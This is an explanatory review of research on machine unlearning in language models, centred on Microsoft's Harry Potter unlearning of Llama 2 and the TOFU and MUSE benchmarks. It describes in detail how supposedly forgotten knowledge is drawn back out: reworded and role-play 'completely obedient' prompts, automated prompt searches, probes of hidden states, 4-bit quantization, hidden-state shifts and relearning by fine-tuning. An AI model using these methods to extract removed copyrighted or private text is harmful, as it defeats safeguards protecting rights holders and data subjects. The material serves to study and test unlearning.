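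These results rely on Familiarity, so the researchers' own criticism of it applies here too. A model can score low on mythology, as on Harry Potter, and still retain knowledge of it. The WHP model may have become less likely to use fantasy vocabulary in general while retaining knowledge of the stories. Someone using it to write about Merlin would see much the same effect as if that knowledge were gone.

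### Telling the original model to play ignorant

If unlearning only changes what the model says, a company could instead instruct the original model not to discuss Harry Potter. Lynch and colleagues tried two such instructions, which lowered Llama 2's Familiarity, but not to the WHP model's level, and had almost no effect on the WHP model.

Thaker and colleagues studied this alternative in more detail. They use the term "guardrails" for both such instructions and filters that check a model's input or output. When the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 was given a short instruction to answer as if it had never known the series, its Familiarity fell by about half. Microsoft's method achieved a larger reduction within 20 training steps.

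Larger models followed the instruction better. With the instruction, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 had a lower Familiarity score than the 7-billion-parameter model had after 20 steps of unlearning. GPT-4 with the instruction beat every Llama 2 model in the comparison, including the fully unlearned one. The researchers acknowledge that comparing a large model with a small one this way isn't entirely fair. Still, the results suggest that the case for unlearning weakens as models get better at following instructions, at least if the goal is to lower Familiarity.

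The instruction also had side effects. The small Llama 2 model kept its scores on ARC-challenge and OpenBookQA, but its score fell from 0.744 to 0.639 on ARC-easy and from 0.577 to 0.189 on HellaSwag. Each HellaSwag question has four possible endings, so random guessing would score about 0.25. Losing the relevant knowledge would only lower the score to that level, so the even lower score suggests that the instruction disrupted how the model handled the test. A company could avoid much of this damage by adding the instruction only when a user mentions Harry Potter.

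Thaker and colleagues assume that users can only send questions through an interface and aren't trying to break the system. They argue that guardrails and fine-tuning can then protect the data equally well. Guardrails offer no protection once the weights are public, because anyone running the model can delete the guardrail instruction.

The researchers note that unlearning may be pointless if people can still get the earlier weights. The original Llama 2 remained available for download, so nobody who wanted Harry Potter content from Llama 2 needed to trick the WHP model. The WHP model was useful as a test of the method, but it couldn't have stopped people from getting that content.

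### Two audits of the released model in 2025

Chen and colleagues also asked the WHP model ordinary questions while studying soft-token attacks, and found that its answers depended heavily on the prompt format. In the chat format, which marks where a user's message begins and ends, questions they reworded by hand recovered all the supposedly forgotten information. They did this during early exploration, and their main question set had only 20 pairs of general trivia plus the examples from Microsoft's model page.

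When given the example prompts from the model page, the WHP model often began its reply with two line breaks. The researchers suspect that it had been overfitted to the format of those prompts. A small change in formatting might therefore determine whether the model appeared to have forgotten Harry Potter, which could help explain why other groups got such different results from it. The researchers concluded that the model is a poor benchmark for unlearning, despite its popularity.

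Haokun Chen also led the second audit, *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which used 35 short factual questions written by GPT-4o. The team discarded questions that Llama 2 and the WHP model both got right or both got wrong. On the rest, Llama 2 had a ROUGE score of 0.973 and the WHP model 0.568.

The score of 0.568 is surprisingly high, because if the filter worked as described, the WHP model should have gotten nearly all the remaining questions wrong. Part of the score may come from wrong answers that share words with the right ones. The filter also favored questions on which the two models differed, so the results don't show how much the WHP model knew overall.

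The audit shows how much the prompt matters. A role-play instruction to be completely obedient raised the score from 0.568 with the plain question to 0.779, and adding sample questions and answers about the series instead raised it to 0.770. But when the researchers combined both techniques and also hid the words "Harry Potter", the score fell to 0.495. The long prompt may have been too complicated for a small model.

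Reversing a question sometimes drew out an answer that the WHP model had failed to give. When asked for the headmaster of Hogwarts, the model replied that there was no character named "Headmaster of Hogwarts", but when asked who Albus Dumbledore was, it answered that he was the headmaster of Hogwarts. This fits the vocabulary argument fairly well, because the training discouraged the model from writing "Dumbledore" but would not have discouraged "headmaster". It doesn't fit perfectly, since "Hogwarts" was also on the list of words to replace.

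The same prompts had less effect on most of the Llama 2 models that had unlearned TOFU authors. An NPO model that had forgotten ten authors scored 0.264 on direct questions and no more than 0.304 with any of the prompts. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to TOFU's forget set, which contains the exact questions used to teach the model about the authors; Microsoft's researchers had no such list for Harry Potter.

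### Re-creations of the method

Some later tests used new models that researchers had trained with Microsoft's method. Their results can't be treated as results for the WHP model, because the training settings and data may differ. To and Le made four such re-creations and tested them on 250 of the original completion prompts, plus the question of who Harry Potter is. They counted how many prompts led to at least one correct Harry Potter reference, first with the prompts as written and then with additions found by an automated search.

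| Model | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After unlearning, with the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B | 0% | 0% | 5.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32.7% | 0% | 8.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 69.7% | 15.5% | 53.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.6% | 22.7% | 67.3% |

To and Le conclude that larger models hide the knowledge instead of losing it. The jump for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 is hard to reconcile with successful forgetting, but the evidence for the 7-billion-parameter model is much weaker. Its rate after the search was 8.4%, not much higher than the 5.2% for the unlearned version of OPT-2.7B, an older Meta model that gave no Harry Potter references before unlearning. The search may therefore produce a few references even when a model knows very little.

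To and Le didn't run the search on the original models, so it's unknown how many references the search would draw from them. This matters because the unlearned version of Llama 3.1 produced references more often with the search than the original did without it.

### How many leaks are too many?

Whether leaks like these make the WHP model a failure depends on what unlearning should guarantee. Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, argue that researchers should stop judging unlearning by how closely a model resembles one retrained without the data. A retrained model can still produce unwanted text, and people whose private information is at stake care mainly about whether the model reveals it. Alkhatib and colleagues prefer a statistical guarantee about the output, such as an upper limit on how often the model leaks. By that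 standard, a model that still contains the Harry Potter books could be acceptable if it almost never revealed them.

The hard part is choosing the questions. Conformal prediction, one of the main recommended techniques, sets its limits using a sample of test cases, and its guarantee holds only if later cases come from the same distribution. A limit calculated from unfinished sentences about Harry Potter might look excellent for the WHP model but fail when users asked trivia questions in the chat format.

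## What hidden states and weights still held

Prompts can only test what a model produces. Because Microsoft had published the WHP model's weights, researchers could also look for Harry Potter knowledge in its hidden states. Other groups used different methods to unlearn Harry Potter and other subjects from Llama-2-7b-chat, then checked which parts of the network had changed.

### How a linear probe works

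A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read information from a model's hidden states. In Llama-2-7b, each layer's hidden state for a token is a list h of 4,096 numbers. For a question with two possible answers, the probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where p is the estimated probability that the first answer is correct, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only the 4,096 numbers in w and the constant b, while the language model stays fixed. The researchers then try the probe on new questions.

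If a linear probe does well, the hidden states contain information that a weighted sum can use to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. That doesn't prove that the model uses this information, since hidden states also carry plenty of incidental detail that later layers may ignore. To show that a detail matters, researchers have to change it and see whether the model's answer changes too.

The probe may also have learned the task by itself, since it trains on labeled examples. If the right answers in a quiz usually sound more magical than the wrong ones, a probe could score well by detecting magical words rather than knowledge of the plot. A good safeguard is to train the same kind of probe on a retain model.

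*An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) found a large gap between hidden states and output after unlearning, though in classifiers rather than language models. Linear probes recovered nearly the original accuracy from the unlearned classifiers. A classifier's final step turns its hidden features into a category. The paper also shows that changing only this step can bring accuracy on the forgotten data close to zero and preserve it on the rest, so a classifier can pass a test of its output with all its hidden features intact.

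### Probes on the WHP model

Lynch and colleagues trained one probe for each layer of Llama 2 and of the WHP model, using the hidden state at the last token of each prompt. The prompts contained their A-or-B trivia questions about Harry Potter.

The probes were about as accurate on the WHP model as on Llama 2 for the easy questions. On the hard ones, they were noticeably less accurate on the WHP model, but the gap was fairly small. The probes for both models were more accurate than Llama 2's own answers on both sets.

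The researchers also tried unsupervised probes, which train without labels. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, gives the model two versions of each question, one with each answer. The probe assigns the versions probabilities p₁ and p₂ of being true, and training minimizes

(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)²

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from assigning 50% to both. The training doesn't determine which side means "true", so Lynch and colleagues used the labels only to decide this.

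On easy questions, unsupervised probes again did about equally well on the two models, and on both they beat Llama 2's own answers. But the probes on the WHP model were unstable, with much lower accuracy at some layers. Lynch and colleagues suspect that the probes at those layers had picked up some other feature that differs between the two versions of a question. On hard questions, the unsupervised probes barely matched the models' own answers, and their accuracy varied from layer to layer.

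Lynch and colleagues conclude that a probe can often recover the correct answer from the WHP model's hidden states even when the model answers wrongly. The supervised result on the hard questions is the best evidence, because a probe can't do well on them just by favoring the answer that sounds like Harry Potter. The easy questions are weaker evidence, since their wrong answers have less to do with the series.

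The probes outperformed Llama 2 itself, which is a little suspicious. Llama 2 may represent more than its answers show, but the probes may also have learned a pattern in how GPT-4 writes wrong answers. The experiment had no retain model to rule out the second explanation. Song and colleagues' search for names inside TOFU models had one, so it is better evidence of leftover knowledge.

### Finding a concept in the weights

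Hidden states exist only while a model processes a prompt, but the weights that produce them remain afterward. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for individual concepts in the weights of Llama-2-7b-chat and OLMo-7B, a model with public training data.

Each layer of such a model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which earlier research has linked to stored facts. The feed-forward part takes a hidden state x and outputs

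o = Σ_j m_j(x) · v_j

Each v_j, called a value vector, is a fixed list of numbers from the weights. The coefficient m_j depends on the input and sets how strongly that vector contributes. Llama-2-7b has 11,008 value vectors in each of its 32 layers, or 352,256 in total.

A value vector has the same length as a hidden state, so the model's output matrix can convert it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones the vector makes more likely. For most vectors, these tokens mean little to a human reader, but for vector 10,513 in layer 20 they include "Harry", "Pot", "Hog", "Vol", "Herm", "wand" and "Ministry".

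To find more of these concept vectors, the researchers discarded 30% of the vectors in each layer using a simple score and had GPT-4 judge whether the top 200 tokens of each remaining vector related to one specific subject. They reviewed the best candidates by hand and kept 130 from Llama 2. They then added random noise to one vector at a time and asked the model about that vector's concept and five others. They kept a vector only if the noise changed the answers about its own concept much more than the other answers. Of the 130 vectors, 105 passed, all between layers 12 and 27. These 105 and another 180 from OLMo make up the ConceptVectors benchmark.

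The researchers then unlearned the concepts with several methods. They measured how much each vector changed and how closely the new answers matched the model's old ones, using BLEU, a score for shared word sequences that reaches 1 for identical texts. These are some of the results for Llama 2:

| Method | Overlap of top tokens | Cosine similarity of vector | Similarity of answers about the concept | Similarity of other answers |
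|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.988 | 0.999 | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| DPO | 0.983 | 0.999 | 0.179 | 0.263 |
| NPO with KL penalty | 0.980 | 0.999 | 0.195 | 0.298 |
| MEMIT | 0.813 | 0.964 | 0.036 | 0.349 |
| Needle | 0.058 | 0.194 | 0.532 | 0.947 |

(MEMIT edits facts directly in a few feed-forward layers. Needle damages only the concept vector, whose position the researchers already know. A cosine similarity of 1 means that two vectors point in exactly the same direction.)

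The overlap is the number of tokens the old and new lists share, divided by the number of distinct tokens across both. An overlap of 0.988 means that only about one of the 200 tokens has dropped out. So after gradient difference, the Harry Potter vector would still promote "Hog" and "Herm" almost exactly as before, although the model's answers about the subject had changed a great deal. After Needle, only about 20 of the 200 tokens remain.

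The answer scores need careful interpretation because BLEU measures wording, not accuracy. The fine-tuning methods (the first three in the table) also changed most of the wording of answers about other concepts, so part of the change in answers about the target may be unrelated to forgetting. Needle altered one vector and left answers about other concepts nearly the same.

Needle succeeded partly because of how the test vectors were chosen. The researchers had kept only vectors whose damage affected the right answers, and they tested Needle on those same vectors. Its score of 0.532 also suggests that much of the knowledge is stored elsewhere. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they examined only the feed-forward layers and that unlearning may have erased related information in other parts of the model. They treat a change in these vectors as necessary for real removal but not sufficient.

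The researchers measured the coefficients for ten concepts in Llama 2 to see whether unchanged vectors could still be activated. On ordinary questions about a concept, its vector had an average coefficient of 2.50 in the original model, 2.14 after gradient difference, and 1.42 after DPO. Two role-play prompts from Lynch and colleagues raised the DPO figure to 2.03 and 2.16, and character strings found by automated search raised it to 2.92, above the original model's 2.50.

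The same attacks raised the coefficients in the original model by similar amounts, so they don't specifically reverse unlearning, but they do show that the vectors still work. After the researchers damaged the vectors with Needle, the similarity of answers about the ten concepts was at most 0.05 under attack, while answers about the other concepts stayed at 0.7 to 0.8. The fine-tuning methods couldn't preserve the other answers that well without leaving the targeted ones much more exposed to attack.

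### What the unlearning changed instead

If fine-tuning barely alters the value vectors, something else must change the model's answers. In a companion paper, *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024), Hong, Zou and colleagues looked for the cause by restoring one part of an unlearned model at a time.

The researchers took ten concepts for each model, including Harry Potter for Llama-2-7b-chat. They unlearned them with DPO and gradient difference, using 6,000 passages per concept. For Llama 2, the passages came from RedPajama, a public imitation of the original Llama training data. They then restored either the old value vectors, the old feed-forward coefficients or the old outputs of the attention parts, five neighboring layers at a time, and computed

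recovery = 1 − (error after restoring) / (error before restoring)

The error is the mean squared difference between the model's logits and those of the original model, over 30 generated tokens for each question. If restoring a part cuts the error from 5 to 1, the recovery is 0.8.

Restoring the value vectors gave a recovery below 0.001 at every layer. Restoring the coefficients in just the last two or three layers gave 0.8 or more, and restoring coefficients and attention together gave over 0.9. Restoring attention alone gave more than 0.3 from the middle layers on, but most of that came from its effect on later coefficients. When the researchers blocked this effect, attention contributed about 0.08 in Llama 2.

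The value-vector result is convincing evidence that these methods worked mainly by changing how strongly the last layers use the value vectors, not by rewriting the vectors. Restoring the original vectors made practically no difference.

The high recovery from restoring the coefficients is harder to interpret because they come from the original model as it processes the same question. By the last layers, that model has already computed most of its answer, so copying its coefficients may put the answer back into the unlearned model. The same copying might also produce a high recovery in a model that had never learned the fact, but Hong and colleagues had no such model to test.

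Neither study used Microsoft's unlearning method, so they don't show what happened to the Harry Potter vector in the WHP model. The vector probably changed little, since the WHP model also came from a short fine-tuning run, at an even lower learning rate than TOFU's.

### How rounding can undo unlearning

A much simpler change to the weights brings in no answers from the original model. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, so that a model fits on cheaper hardware, and people who run open models at home use it all the time. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that it can restore much of what a model seemed to have forgotten. (This is a different group from the one that developed NPO.)

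The basic version rounds every weight w to the nearest point on a grid:

Q(w) = Δ · round(w / Δ), with Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

Here N is the number of bits, Δ is the distance between grid points, and max|w| is the largest weight in the group being rounded. If the largest weight is 0.8, a 4-bit grid has steps of 0.1. Suppose a weight is 0.52 in the original model and unlearning moves it to 0.54. Both round to 0.5, so the change disappears. With 8 bits, the steps are 0.00625, and the weights round to about 0.519 and 0.538, which preserves most of the difference.

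Unlearning usually changes the weights only slightly, because large changes would damage the model. Learning rates are low, and many methods add a retain loss. If most weights round to the same values before and after unlearning, the rounded unlearned model is nearly the same as the rounded original.

Zhang and colleagues write that a change must be larger than Δ to survive rounding, but this is slightly too strict. On a grid of 0.1, a weight that moves from 0.549 to 0.551 rounds to 0.6 instead of 0.5. Small changes rarely have this effect. If the weights are evenly spread, a shift of 0.002 would alter about one rounded weight in 50.

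The main experiments used MUSE, in which Llama 2 is the model for the BBC news articles but not for the Harry Potter books. The researchers tested how well each Llama 2 model could continue the articles word for word and answer questions about them, both at full precision and with 4-bit weights. The scores are ROUGE scores on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Llama 2 model | Continuing articles, full precision | Continuing articles, 4-bit | Questions, full precision | Questions, 4-bit |
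|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 34.2 | 63.9 | 54.4 |
| Retain model | 20.8 | 18.5 | 33.1 | 36.0 |
| Gradient difference | 0.0 | 25.0 | 28.9 | 50.1 |
| KL minimization | 14.1 | 33.8 | 27.1 | 50.9 |
| NPO with retain loss | 0.3 | 33.2 | 46.1 | 51.4 |
| NPO with KL penalty | 16.6 | 34.1 | 36.6 | 53.7 |

After rounding, all four unlearned models showed more knowledge of the articles than the rounded retain model. Their question-answering scores were within about 4 points of the score for the rounded model that had not undergone unlearning. Rounding discards detail and can't add facts about the news, so the knowledge must already have been in the weights. This makes the result one of the clearest demonstrations of suppression in Llama 2.

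The scores on the retain set also support the rounding explanation. KL minimization had damaged the model's knowledge of the articles it was supposed to keep, lowering the score from 55.2 to 23.1. Rounding to 4-bit weights undid this damage along with the forgetting, raising the score to 45.8, close to the rounded original's 48.2. With 8-bit weights, the unlearned models behaved much as they did at full precision, as expected with a finer rounding grid.

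More advanced 4-bit methods, which use sample text to choose how to round the weights, gave similar results on the news data. Plain gradient ascent was an exception. It scored zero before and after rounding, but it had also destroyed the rest of the model's knowledge.

Zhang and colleagues report that, for methods that try to protect the model's other abilities, the share of targeted knowledge the model retains rises on average from 21% to 83% after rounding. That average isn't specific to Llama 2, and percentages like these depend on the baseline. In their example of KL minimization on the Harry Potter books, the share rises from 13% to 89%, but the 89% compares the rounded model with the rounded original. Measured against the full-precision original, it would be 76%, which is still a large recovery.

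They propose making bigger changes to fewer parts of the network. They raised the learning rate to 10⁻⁴, ten times the usual value, and updated only the parts with the largest gradients on the forget set. With NPO and a retain loss, this reduced the 4-bit model's score for continuing the Harry Potter books from 66.0 to 0. With gradient difference, however, it also reduced the model's score on a test of truthfulness from 35.1 to 0.2. They admit that their method is very sensitive to its settings.

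### Unlearning TOFU in five languages

Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, tested whether the pattern extends to two newer models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B, using TOFU translated into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. The models learned TOFU's authors in one language and then unlearned 1% of them in the same or a different language, mostly through DPO with refusals as the preferred answers.

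Forgetting carried over unevenly between languages. Qwen models that had learned about the authors in German scored 90 out of 100 on German questions about the forget set. Unlearning in German lowered the score by 86 points, compared with 41 for English and only 3 for Chinese. A company that made a model unlearn a fact in one language could leave it easily available in another.

The hidden states before and after unlearning were very similar in the early and middle layers and differed mostly in the later ones. That fits the earlier finding that the last layers of Llama 2 caused most of the effect. But Xiang and colleagues point out that similar hidden states don't prove that the model is retrieving the same facts. In another analysis, which used Chinese questions, they found that the models before and after unlearning were already clearly separate by layer 10.

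Their strongest evidence comes from reversing the change. They made another copy of the model unlearn different authors and measured the average shift in its hidden states. Subtracting this shift from the hidden states of the original unlearned model restored about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. Random shifts of the same size had a much smaller effect. Since the correction came from other authors, it couldn't have contained the forgotten answers, so this test avoids the problem with copying coefficients from the original Llama 2.

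These percentages are closer to a worst case than to a typical attack, because the researchers used the forget set itself to choose the strength of the correction. An attacker would also need white-box access. With DPO, the correction may have worked mostly by stopping the model from refusing, but the researchers found the same pattern with gradient ascent and NPO, which don't train the model to refuse.

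## Restoring unlearned text by further training

Fine-tuning can restore knowledge that a model seemed to have unlearned, but the model can also learn from the fine-tuning itself, which makes it hard to tell whether the knowledge was retained or relearned. Rounding a model's weights can't teach it anything, so when Llama 2's knowledge of the BBC articles returned after rounding, that knowledge must still have been in the model after unlearning.

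In a relearning test, researchers fine-tune an unlearned model on a small amount of text, then test it again on the material it seemed to have forgotten. If the model recovers much more than that text could have taught it, the rest was still in its weights.

### The control that relearning needs

It is hard to say how much a text could have taught. Imagine an unlearned model that answers 5% of the test questions correctly, and 60% after an hour of fine-tuning. If the training text contained the answers, a model that had never seen the forget set might reach 60% as well, and the experiment would only confirm that language models can learn. Researchers therefore need to give a retain model exactly the same training. If M + D stands for model M after fine-tuning on text D, and s for its score on the questions,

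excess recovery = s(unlearned model + D) − s(retain model + D)

If the retain model only gets to 15%, the excess is 45 percentage points, and leftover knowledge is the obvious explanation.

An older version of the test measures relearn time, which *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, describes as the number of passes over the forgotten data that an unlearned model needs to regain the original accuracy. The Anamnesis Index divides the time an unlearned model needs to come within a set margin of that accuracy by the time a retrained model needs. If the unlearned model takes 2 passes and the retrained one takes 20, the score is 0.1, which suggests that the unlearned model still had much of the information. Successful unlearning should give a score near 1.

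In benign relearning, the training text doesn't contain the answers being tested. Yoon, Hong and colleagues write in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) that a retrained model would ideally recover nothing from such text. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) tested this on models of knowledge graphs, which represent facts as links between things. But even the retrained model improved on the forgotten facts after an update that included none of them. This can happen because some facts follow from others. For example, a model that learns that Ron Weasley has six siblings can guess their surname.

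The result of the comparison can also depend on the data. *UNO* (2025) reports relearning tests on image generators, with 20 training examples and 50 updates. On handwritten digits, the unlearned models produced fewer of the forgotten images than a retrained model did after the same training. On celebrity faces, they all produced more than the retrained model. Each figure comes from a single run, but without the retrained model it would have been hard to tell which generators still had the forgotten information.

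For language models, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, ran the control on TOFU with the newer Llama 3.2 1B. They trained each model for one more pass over the forget set and measured extraction strength, which runs from 0 to 1. The retain model rose from 0.064 to 0.081, while a model unlearned with RMU rose from 0.105 to 0.420. One pass was evidently too little to learn the answers from scratch, so most of the RMU model's gain must have come from knowledge left after unlearning. Further training can therefore be informative even on text that contains all the answers, provided a retain model is trained the same way for comparison.

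### Fine-tuning the WHP model on the books

In early 2024, Lynch and colleagues fine-tuned the Who's Harry Potter (WHP) model, a version of Llama 2 trained to forget the Harry Potter books, on five-sentence excerpts from the first three books. They used 800 sentences in one run and 8,000 in another, about 1% and 10% of the whole series. They gave the original Llama 2 the same training.

To imitate an attacker with little computing power, they used LoRA with a rank of 8. For a weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the added part is the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

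W_new = W + BA

There is usually also a constant scaling factor. B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they contain 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. The researchers trained on eight excerpts at a time, so one pass took about 20 updates in the small run and 200 in the large one. The training needed only one A6000 graphics card.

After training on 8,000 sentences, the WHP model's Familiarity score came close to that of the original Llama 2, which had no extra training. Its score was not as close after training on 800 sentences, and in both cases it remained below that of a Llama 2 given the same training.

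A tenth of the text restored nearly all of the score, but this doesn't establish that the knowledge had only been suppressed. That would require giving the same training to a model with no knowledge of Harry Potter, and nobody had one. The original Llama 2 is the wrong comparison because it had all its knowledge of the series. Fine-tuning a model that knew very little about the series, such as the OPT-2.7B that To and Le later used, would at least have given a rough comparison.

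Such a model might have scored quite well, because the familiarity measure gives credit for names from the series, and 8,000 sentences from the books are full of them. Lynch and colleagues point out that the test prompts require knowledge of the entire series, while the training text came only from the first three books. But a model can still complete a scene from the sixth book by mentioning Dumbledore, whose name appears in the first.

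Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) make this objection in a footnote in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, writing that some of the test prompts, such as "Harry Potter's friends are", can be answered directly from the training text. The first three books mention Ron and Hermione often. A model could have learned those names from the excerpts, remembered them from before unlearning, or both, and the experiment can't show which.

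### Recovering Hermione from a book without her

In June 2024, Hu and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University posted experiments on restoring unlearned text. They assume an attacker who can fine-tune the unlearned model, either by downloading its weights or through a paid service, but who has neither the original model nor the full forget set. A company could also restore the unlearned text by accident if it trained an unlearned model on harmless trivia for a fan site.

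To avoid the flaw in the earlier test, the researchers removed the answer from the text used for further training. They tested a re-creation of the WHP model rather than the original. To build it, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7b on text from the Harry Potter novels, questions and answers about them, and fan discussions. They then used Microsoft's method to generate alternative labels for the same text and trained the model on those labels.

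For relearning, the researchers took one of the books and deleted every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger", which left plenty of text about her friends. They trained the unlearned model on this text with LoRA, then asked it ten questions written by GPT-4 to which the answer is Hermione Granger, such as which Hogwarts student has a Time-Turner. They counted an answer as correct if it contained the name.

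When unlearning had been shallow, meaning that the model had gone through few unlearning steps, relearning recovered the name in over 70% of cases. The more unlearning steps the model had gone through, the harder it was to get the name back. Training for longer didn't always help. In one example, the question was which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves:

| Stage | Answer |
|---|---|
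| After unlearning | Emily |
| After 400 relearning steps | Hermione Granger |
| After 1,600 relearning steps | Dolores Umbridge |

The middle answer is good evidence of suppression, because the training text didn't contain the name "Hermione Granger" and no model would produce it by chance. Hu and colleagues list no control for this experiment, but a control matters less here than in most relearning tests. Their usual control, training the ordinary pretrained model on the relearning text, would not have helped because ordinary Llama 2 can already identify Hermione.

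The 70% figure is weaker than it sounds, because all ten questions have the same answer. A model that had only regained the habit of naming Hermione whenever someone mentioned Hogwarts would get ten out of ten. A few questions about Ginny or Luna would have shown whether the model remembered what Hermione did or just her name. (The Umbridge answer shows that it didn't name Hermione every time, at least late in training.)

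The lower success rate after deeper unlearning also has more than one possible explanation. The extra unlearning steps may have removed the knowledge, or suppressed it so strongly that this amount of further training couldn't bring it back. They may also have damaged the model's ability to answer questions of any kind.

In a variation, the researchers deleted only the words "Hermione" and "Ron" from the text and left the surnames. They prompted the model with a short description of the series that ended with "Harry Potter's friends are", much like the prompt they had criticized. The model named a Sarah and a Tomas before relearning, and Hermione Granger and Ron Weasley afterward. This single published example shows that such recovery can happen, but not how often.

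### Recovering a passage from general facts

For copyright, a model's ability to reproduce a novel's text matters more than its ability to name the characters. Hu and colleagues tested reproduction with eight paragraphs from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on the paragraphs until it had memorized much of them, then used gradient ascent, gradient difference or NPO to make it unlearn them.

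To make the relearning text, the researchers asked GPT for at least 1,000 words of facts about Harry, Ron and Hermione. The resulting summary covered their birthdays, wands, personalities and friendships. The researchers made sure that it contained no text from the excerpt.

They then chose 15 random 80-word pieces of the excerpt and gave the model the first half of each to continue. They scored the continuations with the F1 version of ROUGE-L, which also lowers the score for unnecessary words. The model scored high after memorizing the excerpt and much lower after unlearning it. Training on the general facts raised the score again, most clearly when the unlearning method was gradient ascent or NPO.

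This experiment has the control that the Hermione test lacks. The researchers were trying to undo the fine-tuning on the excerpt, so a Llama 2 without that fine-tuning can stand in for a retain model. It scored 0.1446 on the 15 pieces before training on the facts and 0.1407 afterward. The facts therefore taught it nothing useful about the passage. (The researchers name the base version of Llama 2 for this control, although the main experiment used the chat version. The mismatch is unlikely to matter much.)

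The control also shows that a model scores about 0.14 just by writing ordinary English about Harry, because some words will match. Gradient ascent can reduce a model to writing gibberish, which might score close to zero. Training on any normal prose could then raise the score to about 0.14 by repairing the model's grammar. Only a score above that level suggests that the model remembers the passage.

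A published example leaves little doubt that further training can restore unlearned text. One prompt ends with Harry hoping for letters from "his best friends Ron and". The book continues with "Hermione" and 17 more words about how Harry had given up expecting news from them. After relearning, the model reproduced all 18 words exactly. It could have inferred "Hermione" from facts about the characters, but not the other 17 words.

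Even the failed example contains some of the unlearned text. The prompt leads up to Harry's memory of the graveyard where Cedric died. The relearned model instead wrote a garbled passage about Harry's owl, Hedwig, which included the phrase "her beak still full of frog". That phrase comes from elsewhere in the excerpt, so a score based only on the expected continuation would not count it.

Fifteen pieces are a small sample, and they probably aren't independent. They total 1,200 words and come from an excerpt of only eight paragraphs, so some of them are likely to overlap. An average score also doesn't show whether the model recited a few pieces perfectly or recovered small parts of many, a difference that would matter to someone worried about copyright.

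### Why the extra fine-tuning matters

Both of these Llama 2 models had been fine-tuned on Harry Potter text before unlearning, so they differed from the models Meta released. Neither was the WHP model, and the excerpt experiment didn't use Microsoft's unlearning method. These results therefore don't show that further training on trivia would make the WHP model reproduce text from *The Order of the Phoenix*.

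The ordinary Llama 2 scored only 0.14 at continuing the excerpt, which suggests that it had never memorized those paragraphs well, even if they were in its pretraining data. So Hu and colleagues had to make the model memorize the text before they could test whether unlearning removed it.

That is a reasonable way to build a test, and TOFU works in much the same way. But information learned in short, intensive training, like the facts about TOFU's fictitious writers, may behave differently from information learned in pretraining, and it might be unusually easy to restore.

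There is also an argument that fine-tuned knowledge should be easier to remove than pretrained knowledge. The model from before fine-tuning lacks the fine-tuned knowledge, so unlearning only has to get back to something similar. For pretrained knowledge, nobody has such a model. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) develops this argument for models that handle both images and text, and reports that unlearning methods made these models forget pretrained knowledge more slowly than fine-tuned knowledge.

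If the same holds for Llama 2, the methods in Hu and colleagues' experiments failed at the easier task, and the WHP model could have even more knowledge that further training could restore. The evidence for that is indirect, and a more direct test would be to fine-tune the released WHP model on the book without Hermione and ask it the same ten questions, along with some about other characters.

The re-creation may also differ from the WHP model in its use of LoRA. Hu and colleagues' settings suggest that they used LoRA for the unlearning as well as the relearning, and in other experiments they found that unlearning with LoRA was especially easy to reverse. Their success rate of over 70% might therefore be higher than it would be for the WHP model.

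### Relearning with the invented authors

Hu and colleagues also ran a relearning experiment on TOFU, with Phi-1.5 instead of Llama 2. They used gradient ascent to make the model forget the ten authors in the 5% split. They then trained it on questions and answers that mentioned only one book by each author, and asked it for the authors' other books.

The unlearned model could no longer name *Le Petit Sultan*, a novel by Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, but it could again after 30 relearning steps. For a model that had gone through 30 unlearning steps, the success rate was 40% after 30 relearning steps, 30% after 48 and 20% after 60. With too much relearning, the model began to imitate the titles in the relearning text. It produced "Promise by the River Algiers", a variation on *Promise by the Seine*, the only title by this author in that text.

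As a control, the researchers gave the same training to a Phi-1.5 model that had never been trained on TOFU, and it produced none of the missing titles. This control differs slightly from a retain model, which would have been trained on the other 190 authors and might be better at generating plausible titles. But even a retain model would have almost no chance of producing "Le Petit Sultan".

The scoring was also strict. For another author, the relearned model answered "The Whispering Heart" when the correct title was *The Whisper of Hearts*, and the researchers counted it as a failure. That was probably the right decision, because titles like these are common enough that a retain model might produce a similar one.

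Two other groups tested relearning on TOFU with Llama 2 itself. In the paper introducing SimNPO, Fan and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned Llama-2-7b-chat models for three passes on 40 questions, a fifth of the 5% forget set. They chose either random questions or those with the shortest answers. Forget quality dropped as training went on, but more slowly for SimNPO than for NPO. NPO was particularly vulnerable to training on the short answers, which fits their earlier finding that NPO unlearns short answers less thoroughly.

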